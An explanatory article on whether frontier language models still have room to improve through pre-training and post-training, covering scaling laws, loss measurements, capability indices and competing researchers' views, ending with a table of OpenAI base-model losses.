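# How much room is left for gains from pre-training and post-training in frontier language models

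## What pre-training and post-training are, and what "room for gains" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. Post-training is all the later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length and finish tasks. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

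Both stages have produced large gains, and researchers disagree about how much more either can produce. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use the word "room" to mean at least three different things.

### From raw text to finished assistant

Most frontier developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training a family of models. The 32-billion-parameter version is well below the 2026 frontier, but the training process that turned raw text into an assistant is typical.

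In pre-training, the first stage, the network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. The Olmo team repeated this over about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, code and academic papers, which took about 44 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors. This stage gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Asked for a bread recipe, it may write one, or it may write a forum thread in which several people ask for the same recipe.

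Supervised fine-tuning deals with that by training the base model to predict good responses to example requests, which developers collect. The objective is the same as before, and only the data have changed. For Olmo 3 Think, the version built for reasoning, many of the responses contain a long, worked "thinking trace" before the answer.

Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and judging which of two answers is better is usually easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and RL then moves the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The Olmo team used a simpler related method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

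A reward model is only a learned approximation of human judgement, but a program can grade some tasks directly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the same procedure with an automatic checker instead of the reward model. A checker can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a program against its tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training on long tasks in which the model works inside a software sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated customer, and a verifier scores the outcome.

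The remaining ingredient is inference compute, the computation used to produce each answer rather than to train the model. A model that has gone through this kind of RL can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It often does better the longer it reasons, but longer reasoning uses more compute. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking switched on.

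The whole training sequence for Olmo 3 took about 56 days. Nine of those went to post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. At $2 per processor-hour, the whole sequence would have cost roughly $2.75 million.

### Where the line blurs

In practice, most developers now add a stage called mid-training between these two. The model continues next-token prediction on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, usually with much longer documents. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model on about 1.9 trillion. The data is chosen to prepare the model for later training. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and thinking traces, and the K2 Team added records of AI agents performing tasks.

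Developers disagree on whether mid-training belongs to pre-training or post-training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists mid-training, on about 60 billion tokens of instruction data, as the first stage of post-training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) places reasoning and agent data in the last phase of pre-training. The number of tokens no longer separates the stages either. The final fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion on which OpenAI pre-trained GPT-3 in 2020.

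Synthetic data also blur the line between pre-training and post-training. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens are synthetic, including worked solutions, rewritten documents and material in the style of fine-tuning examples. Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger one, has a similar effect because it can build the results of one model's post-training into the starting point for another. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, nominally the starting point for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned in part from an earlier version of R1.

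This matters for anyone trying to credit gains to one stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares models that received identical fine-tuning, with and without mid-training beforehand. On one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, 280 billion tokens of mid-training raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a larger contrast from an experiment called OctoThinker. The same RL recipe produced strong reasoning gains on Alibaba's Qwen models and failed on Meta's Llama, and the guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training. The two model families differ in many other ways, so this explanation is less certain than the result. Still, a large score gain during RL may be due in good part to data the model was trained on months earlier.

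When a line between pre-training and post-training is needed, the training objective and the breadth of the data are the most workable guide. Mid-training still trains the model to predict tokens over a broad mix of data, so it fits better with pre-training, and the base model is the model that mid-training produces. The Olmo team also draws the line after mid-training.

### Loss and perplexity

A single number, the cross-entropy loss, tracks progress in pre-training. It is the average of −ln *p* over text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gave every correct token a probability of one.

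Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which expresses the same quantity in a more intuitive form. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

Losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The losses OpenAI published for its own models were all below 1, but it measured them on its internal codebase, so they aren't comparable with a loss of 1.94 on web text and books.

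### The scaling laws

The loss became so important because researchers discovered that it falls predictably. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of model size, amount of data and training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Under a power law, every doubling has the same proportional effect. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute efficiently cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

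The same work supplied the standard estimate of training compute. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more. Training *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP).

Developers with a fixed compute budget must choose between training a larger model and training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the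 model and is normally reduced towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the claim. DeepMind had already built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the smaller model won clearly across a wide range of tests. Their formula for the loss has borne its name ever since:

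L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*E* is the loss floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only *N* parameters, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on only *D* tokens. Fitting the constants to the experiments gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding them to the floor gives a loss of 1.94, about 0.25 above the floor. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten raises compute a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to 6 × 10^25, and reduces the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086. The loss is then 1.81, about 0.12 above the floor. The extra compute halves the gap between the loss and the floor, but the total loss falls by only 6 per cent and the perplexity falls from 7 to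 6.1.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. This gave different constants, including a floor of 1.82. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published exponents had made the fit worse. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The new constants imply about 20, so the practical advice still holds.

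| Constants | Floor | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Above the floor | Loss at ten times both | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.247 | 1.81 | 0.124 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.157 | 1.89 | 0.069 |

The rough halving holds under both sets of constants, but the estimate of what is left after the hundredfold increase is little more than half as large with the re-estimated constants as with the originals. Both columns of losses are also extrapolations, since the fitted runs stopped at 16 billion parameters.

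*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users wants a small model that is cheap to run, and will train it on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter.

### Three meanings of "room"

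In the formula, room is the gap between today's loss and the floor. Post-training has equivalent limits, such as a score of 100 per cent on a benchmark or the level at which a fitted RL curve flattens out. Measuring the gap requires knowing where the limit is. A correction made two years ago to a fitting program changed the estimate of Chinchilla's floor by 0.13, which is about as large as the gap that remained after a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI says it does not know the inherent entropy of the data on which it measures its own models.

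People who talk about walls and plateaus often mean a limit on resources instead. Under the formula, another tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens would bring another halving after the one in the table. That would take 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Whether anyone can train such a model depends on money, chips, electricity and the supply of text. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises the philosopher's argument that the scaling laws describe returns so poor that progress must soon hit a wall unless something new turns up, such as AI that speeds up AI research. But the laws hold the training method fixed, and a better method can reach the same loss with less compute, so a limit on resources does not necessarily stop progress.

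A lower loss is useful only if it makes a model more capable, and the formula and its constants don't show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model at 1.94 cannot. OpenAI argues that as the loss nears its floor, smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in ability. This is OpenAI's interpretation of a few generations of its own models, and it is hard to check because the height of the floor is unknown. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a similar argument about inference compute in reply to Ord. Logarithmic returns look bad for everyday use, but there may be thresholds, so that a single $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The reply is unsure whether such thresholds exist.

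Two people can therefore accept the same loss curve and still disagree about how much room is left for gains. One may think a 6 per cent improvement in loss is too small to justify a hundredfold increase in compute, while the other expects that improvement to separate a model that drafts proofs from one that finishes them.

### Two common units

Loss does not measure most of what post-training improves. OpenAI points out that long chains of reasoning raise capability drastically without lowering perplexity at all. To compare pre-training and post-training, researchers need units that apply to both.

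Compute-equivalent gain is one measure of how much an improvement helps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where *C* is the compute used to train a model and *C′* is the estimated compute an unimproved model would have needed to match that model's score after the improvement. An improvement worth five times the training compute therefore has a gain of 5. Researchers also apply the measure to loss, as in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. A training method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a gain of 2.

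Epoch AI put the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, over GPT-4o at roughly 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The gain can vary widely between tasks. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, combined fine-tuning on examples with training on human preferences, using about 0.3 per cent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate its gain at over 3,900 for following instructions, over 130 on some other language benchmarks and nothing on many more. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies to a particular technique on a particular task, and shouldn't be treated as a general multiplier on the model. Very large values are also partly hypothetical because, as Epoch AI notes, there may not be enough text in the world for the larger training run they are based on.

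The other unit is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A combined score is useful because benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and old and new models are seldom tested on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), where α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α set to 1, a model one unit higher scores 73 per cent, and two further units raise the score only to 95 per cent. Because the curve flattens near the top, scores on a nearly solved benchmark are poor evidence of which model is stronger. The paper fits all these numbers at once to 1,324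 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts.

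Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken, presumably because Anthropic had optimised for code. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. The ECI scores whole systems, including their post-training and usually their long reasoning, so it can't show whether a ten-point rise came from a better base model, more RL or longer thinking.

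## Four views of where the remaining gains are

At the end of 2024, pre-training seemed to be running out of room, and progress seemed to have moved to post-training. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that the leading developers had released hardly any larger models that year, while their smaller models did surprisingly well. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all disappointed with recent large training runs. OpenAI had also just released o1, whose gains came from RL and long reasoning.

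In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models, and both series fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before. That reopened the question, and researchers now defend at least four positions. Some of them wrote before the losses came out, so the dates of their statements matter.

### Pre-training creates abilities and later stages bring them out

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its losses in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In his simplified picture, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a compressor on a vast body of unstructured data, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning and RL to elicit what the compressor can already do. (A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so training a better predictor is the same task as training a better compressor.) In this picture, new abilities come from pre-training,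 and nobody chooses them in advance.

Pachocki's evidence is the history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, which made the original ChatGPT possible. GPT-4 could use a chain of reasoning productively. Striking results in cybersecurity and mathematics followed in 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that it began getting groundbreaking results once it moved to a base model with a loss of about 0.76.

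GPT-4 is the important case in this list because, according to Pachocki, it could already reason in steps. He says OpenAI noticed this and then built reasoning models to bring the ability out. If he is right, the gains from RL since 2024 came partly from pre-training done in 2022, though many people treat o1 as the point at which RL took over from pre-training.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI systems could conceivably produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training, much as they did in mathematics. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a capable model might find them. Better models would then find ways to lower the loss further, producing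 still better models. He attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part of it to automation.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reaches a similar view from outside the large companies. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, divides the work into three parts. Pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools and manages its work) lets it apply that knowledge. He thinks people stopped discussing pre-training because it had become boring, and he expects the large developers to keep investing in unglamorous questions such as how much code to put in the training mix. He still wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside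 OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much came from more compute.

Google's researchers had made a similar claim a year earlier. When the company released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a technical leader of the project, wrote that better pre-training had helped to produce as large a jump as the team had ever seen, and that he saw no limit ahead. He was also optimistic about post-training, which he described as having a lot of room for better algorithms.

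Pachocki's case is weakest where it links the loss to the abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts his account of the mathematics results but doubts that it shows the lower loss caused them, since everything else about the models was improving over the same period. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, which makes his prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 hard to refute. Some new ability will very probably appear around the time OpenAI reaches that range, and people could credit it to the lower loss whether or not the loss was responsible.

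### Reinforcement learning raises ability while the loss stays the same

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 work on scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses in return and objected that loss does not capture the gains from RL. In one of his examples, reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, the company's reasoning model, yet scored 12 points lower on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

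The economic argument for post-training is at least as strong. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training compute as on post-training compute, or around $200 million against $2 million for GPT-4.5. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to triple post-training compute that helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. At those prices, tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training. A developer who can get the same improvement for a hundredth of the money will scale post-training first. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

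This argument weakens as spending on RL grows. After that spending triples four or five times, post-training costs about as much as pre-training, and the choice between them depends on how much each improves the model per dollar. The cheap early gains show that developers had neglected post-training, but they don't show that it has the higher ceiling.

People who are optimistic about RL's longer-term prospects usually point to a feedback loop. When a model solves a hard problem by reasoning at length, the developer can train the next model on the worked solution. That model can then attempt harder problems and produce better solutions. If this continues to work, progress will depend much less on the supply of human-written text. Sceptics expect the loop to give one large boost, after which progress will return to its older pace. They want evidence that training on mathematics and code makes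 models much better at tasks they weren't trained on.

That concern has some support from researchers who think RL has been very productive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the faster progress since 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check. If most of the remaining post-training gains are in programming, mathematics and other gradable tasks, they could be very large and still leave out much of what people want from an AI system, such as good judgement about which research project to start.

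The strong version of this position is that post-training has the most room left, and that progress could continue for a long time on base models no better than today's. Kaplan supplies the best argument for it but does not endorse it. He calls the loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model is after pre-training, a forecast that would be of little use if the base model hardly mattered. According to 机器之心, he confirms that the model with the lowest loss in Anthropic's chart is also the strongest one the company has deployed internally. He also argues that more capable base models generalise better from alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, although he describes the evidence as preliminary.

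Kaplan says that developers can substitute RL for pre-training. If they agreed to a limit on the loss alone, he expects they would turn to smaller, cheaper base models and train them with much heavier RL. He wouldn't worry about that unless he thought it would work fairly well. But RL could substitute for pre-training over some range without having more room for gains in the long run.

### Extra training compute buys less than it used to

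Toby Ord, the philosopher whose argument about poor returns came up in the previous section, thinks that compute growth has slowed and that each tenfold increase is worth less in practice. Developers used to multiply the compute behind their leading models by more than ten each year, and he estimates that they now multiply it by less than three. One possible reason each increase is worth less is that a developer who has already trained on all the books can only add poorer material, such as Reddit comments. Ord does not dispute the scaling laws, and he wouldn't be surprised if the loss had followed them throughout.

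Ord's main evidence is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI was disappointed with the result and soon withdrew it. Developers sometimes answer that very large models are too expensive to offer to the public. Ord accepts this as part of the explanation for the slowdown, but not as a defence. He estimates that scaling up pre-training now contributes roughly half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4, and he leaves open whether the decline is temporary.

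Ord is also doubtful about RL. He accepts that it has made models much better, but he thinks most of the benefit comes from letting them use longer chains of reasoning productively. RL also improves answers of a fixed length, but he thinks it does so too little to drive progress. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, whereas someone has to pay for long reasoning with each answer. Ord therefore expects less progress from scaling up training compute than many people assumed, with more of it coming from inference compute, and he lengthens his estimate of how long advanced AI will take.

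There is a good argument that GPT-4.5 was too small a test of pre-training, and that the hardware for a proper one will arrive only between 2028 and 2030. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the compute, so people who expected a similar improvement from ten times the compute were bound to be disappointed. Scaling laws predict only modest returns from a tenfold increase. On this view, the rapid increase in RL compute from 2025 to 2027 is a one-time boost, and pre-training is the slower trend that continues after it.

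Ord made these arguments before OpenAI published its losses, and the steep fall in 2026 seems to count against them. According to Mowshowitz, Ord has since raised the concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data. Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't contradict Ord's main claim, which is about the returns from adding processors and explicitly excludes gains from researchers finding more efficient ways to train.

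Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead the research lab at the AI company Cohere, expects more from better data, better training methods and better use of compute after training than from larger models. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, which should not happen if size mattered most. She thinks the field's attachment to size has drawn attention away from other ways to improve models.

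This argument has since gained unexpected support from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

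Kaplan's emphasis has changed considerably. In an earlier set of slides, *Human Level AI by 2030?*, he attributed AI progress mostly to increasing resources, with scale taking the place of complicated algorithms. Kaplan (2025) still gave scale the leading role in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk at AI Startup School. His central claim, according to the notes *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, was that performance improves predictably with more compute and data in both pre-training and RL. By the end of 2026 he was saying that algorithmic progress had become the main source of capability growth.

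AI development can still require a large budget. Kaplan regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, beyond the visible final training run. The success of small models can also depend on unreleased large ones. Understanding AI relays a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 and kept it in-house, using it to generate data and judge answers to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If small models catch up this way, Hooker is right about which models people end up using, but less clearly right about how much compute it takes to make them.

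### Current methods cannot learn as people do

People who hold the fourth view generally accept that models will keep improving, but they think the improvement will not include the essential ability to learn well from a small amount of experience.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published in Transformer, uses driving to illustrate the problem. Its author learned to drive as a teenager in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still makes mistakes that a person would find strange. Language models have been trained on everything written about driving, yet they cannot drive. Their parameters also stop changing once training ends, so a deployed model does not get better at a job by doing it for a month.

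Ilya Sutskever is the most prominent holder of this view, partly because he co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped persuade the field that scale works. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now that computers are so large, he said, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

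Sutskever based his argument about generalisation on a comparison between two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because developers train them intensively on problems like those in the tests. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

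Within days of the interview, Sutskever corrected the many people who had taken it to mean that scaling had stopped working. He wrote that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. This correction resolves most of his apparent disagreement with Pachocki about the next few years.

Yann LeCun is more categorical. In 2025, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI, and the French publication Alliancy reported him making the same objection in September 2026. He thinks the problem is what the models learn to predict. A language model has to predict the exact next token, and a comparable video model has to predict every pixel, including details that don't affect what happens next. LeCun wants systems that predict a compressed description of the world and learn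 from the consequences of their own actions. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build these systems, known as world models.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, is closer to the mainstream. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he put artificial general intelligence about a decade away and named continual learning as one of several things that today's agents lack. He also criticized RL because, when an attempt succeeds, the usual training methods make every step in it more likely, including the mistaken ones. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and he did not expect anything to replace language models entirely.

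The position all three share has few consequences that anyone can check soon. Transformer concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working, and that language models might reach general intelligence before any alternative is ready. Strong benchmark results would not refute LeCun, who would say the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A fairer test would be whether a model can become good at an unfamiliar job within weeks, from about as much experience as a new employee gets and without its developer retraining it. If ordinary language models with better memory could do that, the case for a new architecture would be much weaker.

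### Which views are compatible

Pachocki and Kaplan agree on most of the facts. Pachocki concedes that his measure misses the gains from long reasoning, and Kaplan uses the loss to forecast how strong a model will be. Much of their remaining disagreement is over the word "elicit". If a base model almost never solves a problem but solves it reliably after RL, one person can say that RL taught the skill and another that RL elicited it.

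If RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, then training a given base model harder should eventually stop helping, and the next large gains will require a better base model. If RL teaches new abilities, a developer could keep improving the product for years without changing the base model. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 can't settle this, because they differ in both base model and post-training. A more useful experiment would apply the same RL to several base models, increase the amount, and measure whether each model's performance levels off and whether the better base models level off higher.

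Ord says that adding processors brings smaller gains than it used to, and Pachocki says that the loss is falling quickly. These claims would also both be true if better methods account for most of the fall, which is roughly what McCandlish and Kaplan report from Anthropic. However, Pachocki credits investment in compute as well as research, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed.

Ord's view is harder to reconcile with that of the optimists about RL, who think this stage of training has years of improvement left. He thinks the money spent on RL mostly buys longer answers, along with a smaller permanent improvement. The two sides would expect different results from a comparison of models with more and less RL at the same reasoning length.

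Sutskever's position is compatible with almost any view of the near future, but LeCun's conflicts with Pachocki's over what lowering the loss can produce. Pachocki believes that doing so keeps producing abilities nobody foresaw, including GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. That is a form of learning from very little experience, although the model retains nothing once the prompt is gone. Someone who takes these surprises seriously will hesitate to rule out lasting learning emerging the same way. LeCun rules it out because he thinks the training objective itself is wrong.

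### The questions that divide them

Anyone citing the published curves needs to know whether the loss is really still falling and how much it costs to lower it. A drop could come from more compute, better methods or a change in how a developer measures loss. It is also unclear how much a lower loss improves capabilities. 机器之心 reports a METR analysis which found that OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Pachocki's case depends on lower loss leading to greater capabilities, so it would be weakened more than anyone else's if the two stayed out of step for long.

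The stage that produced most of the gains may differ from year to year. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If so, people who said in 2025 that pre-training was finished were right about the previous two years but wrong to assume the trend would continue.

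Pachocki's picture suggests that RL should saturate at a level that depends on the base model. Ord expects further gains from RL to become too expensive, while the optimists expect better training tasks to keep raising the limit. RL could also run short of tasks that a computer can grade before it reaches any limit in the models.

Data and compute could run short even if both stages would otherwise keep producing gains. Sutskever argued in December 2024 that pre-training in its familiar form would end because there is only one internet, and Ord's remark about books and Reddit comments reflects a similar worry. The usual answers are synthetic data and more efficient training. Hooker's argument and the figures from Anthropic suggest that efficiency gains account for much of the recent progress, but they don't show how long those gains can continue, or whether they would continue if developers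 had less compute for experiments.

People who think something is missing disagree about what it is. A model might need only a much longer context window or a good external memory, so that it can look up what happened last month. It might instead need to update its parameters as it works. Or the architecture may be the problem, in which case adding memory to a language model would produce a better-informed system that still learns slowly.

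## Whether pre-training has stalled

OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2025, and then improved quickly in 2026. Outsiders could not confirm either fact at the time, because developers kept their models' losses secret. People who thought pre-training had stalled relied on press leaks, one disappointing release, and the absence of products they had expected.

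### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI was training as a successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

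The models on the market seemed to fit these reports. As Understanding AI pointed out, Google had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for "later this year" and then removed those words from its website.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, disputed the reports. It said that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as expected for its size and that Anthropic preferred to use it to improve a smaller model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of a large model's ability to a mid-sized one, few customers would pay five times as much for the large one.

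Understanding AI suspected both accounts were true. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for the best version of o1, so some customers would clearly pay for a much better model, and a developer that had one would probably sell it. That is a reasonable inference about products but weaker evidence about pre-training, because a model can predict text better than any before it and still not be worth five times the price.

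In a January 2025 draft, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) cited "growing evidence" that pre-training might be hitting a wall. This worried him because the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were all about to pass or revise AI laws, and most of that work assumed that larger pre-training runs would produce more advanced AI.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, warned that day that the model was expensive and would not crush benchmarks. Two months later OpenAI released o3, which had a weaker base model but much more RL, and it did better than GPT-4.5 on most hard reasoning tests. This looked like confirmation to people who already suspected that pre-training had stalled, because OpenAI had used about ten times GPT-4's compute to pre-train GPT-4.5 and then got better results from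 RL.

### OpenAI's losses, model by model

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki gave approximate values for the main turning points, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the more precise values that Kaplan used for several models from 2024 and 2025.

| OpenAI model | Released | Loss of its base model |
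|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | near 0.82 |
| Model behind the mathematics results | 2026 | about 0.76 |

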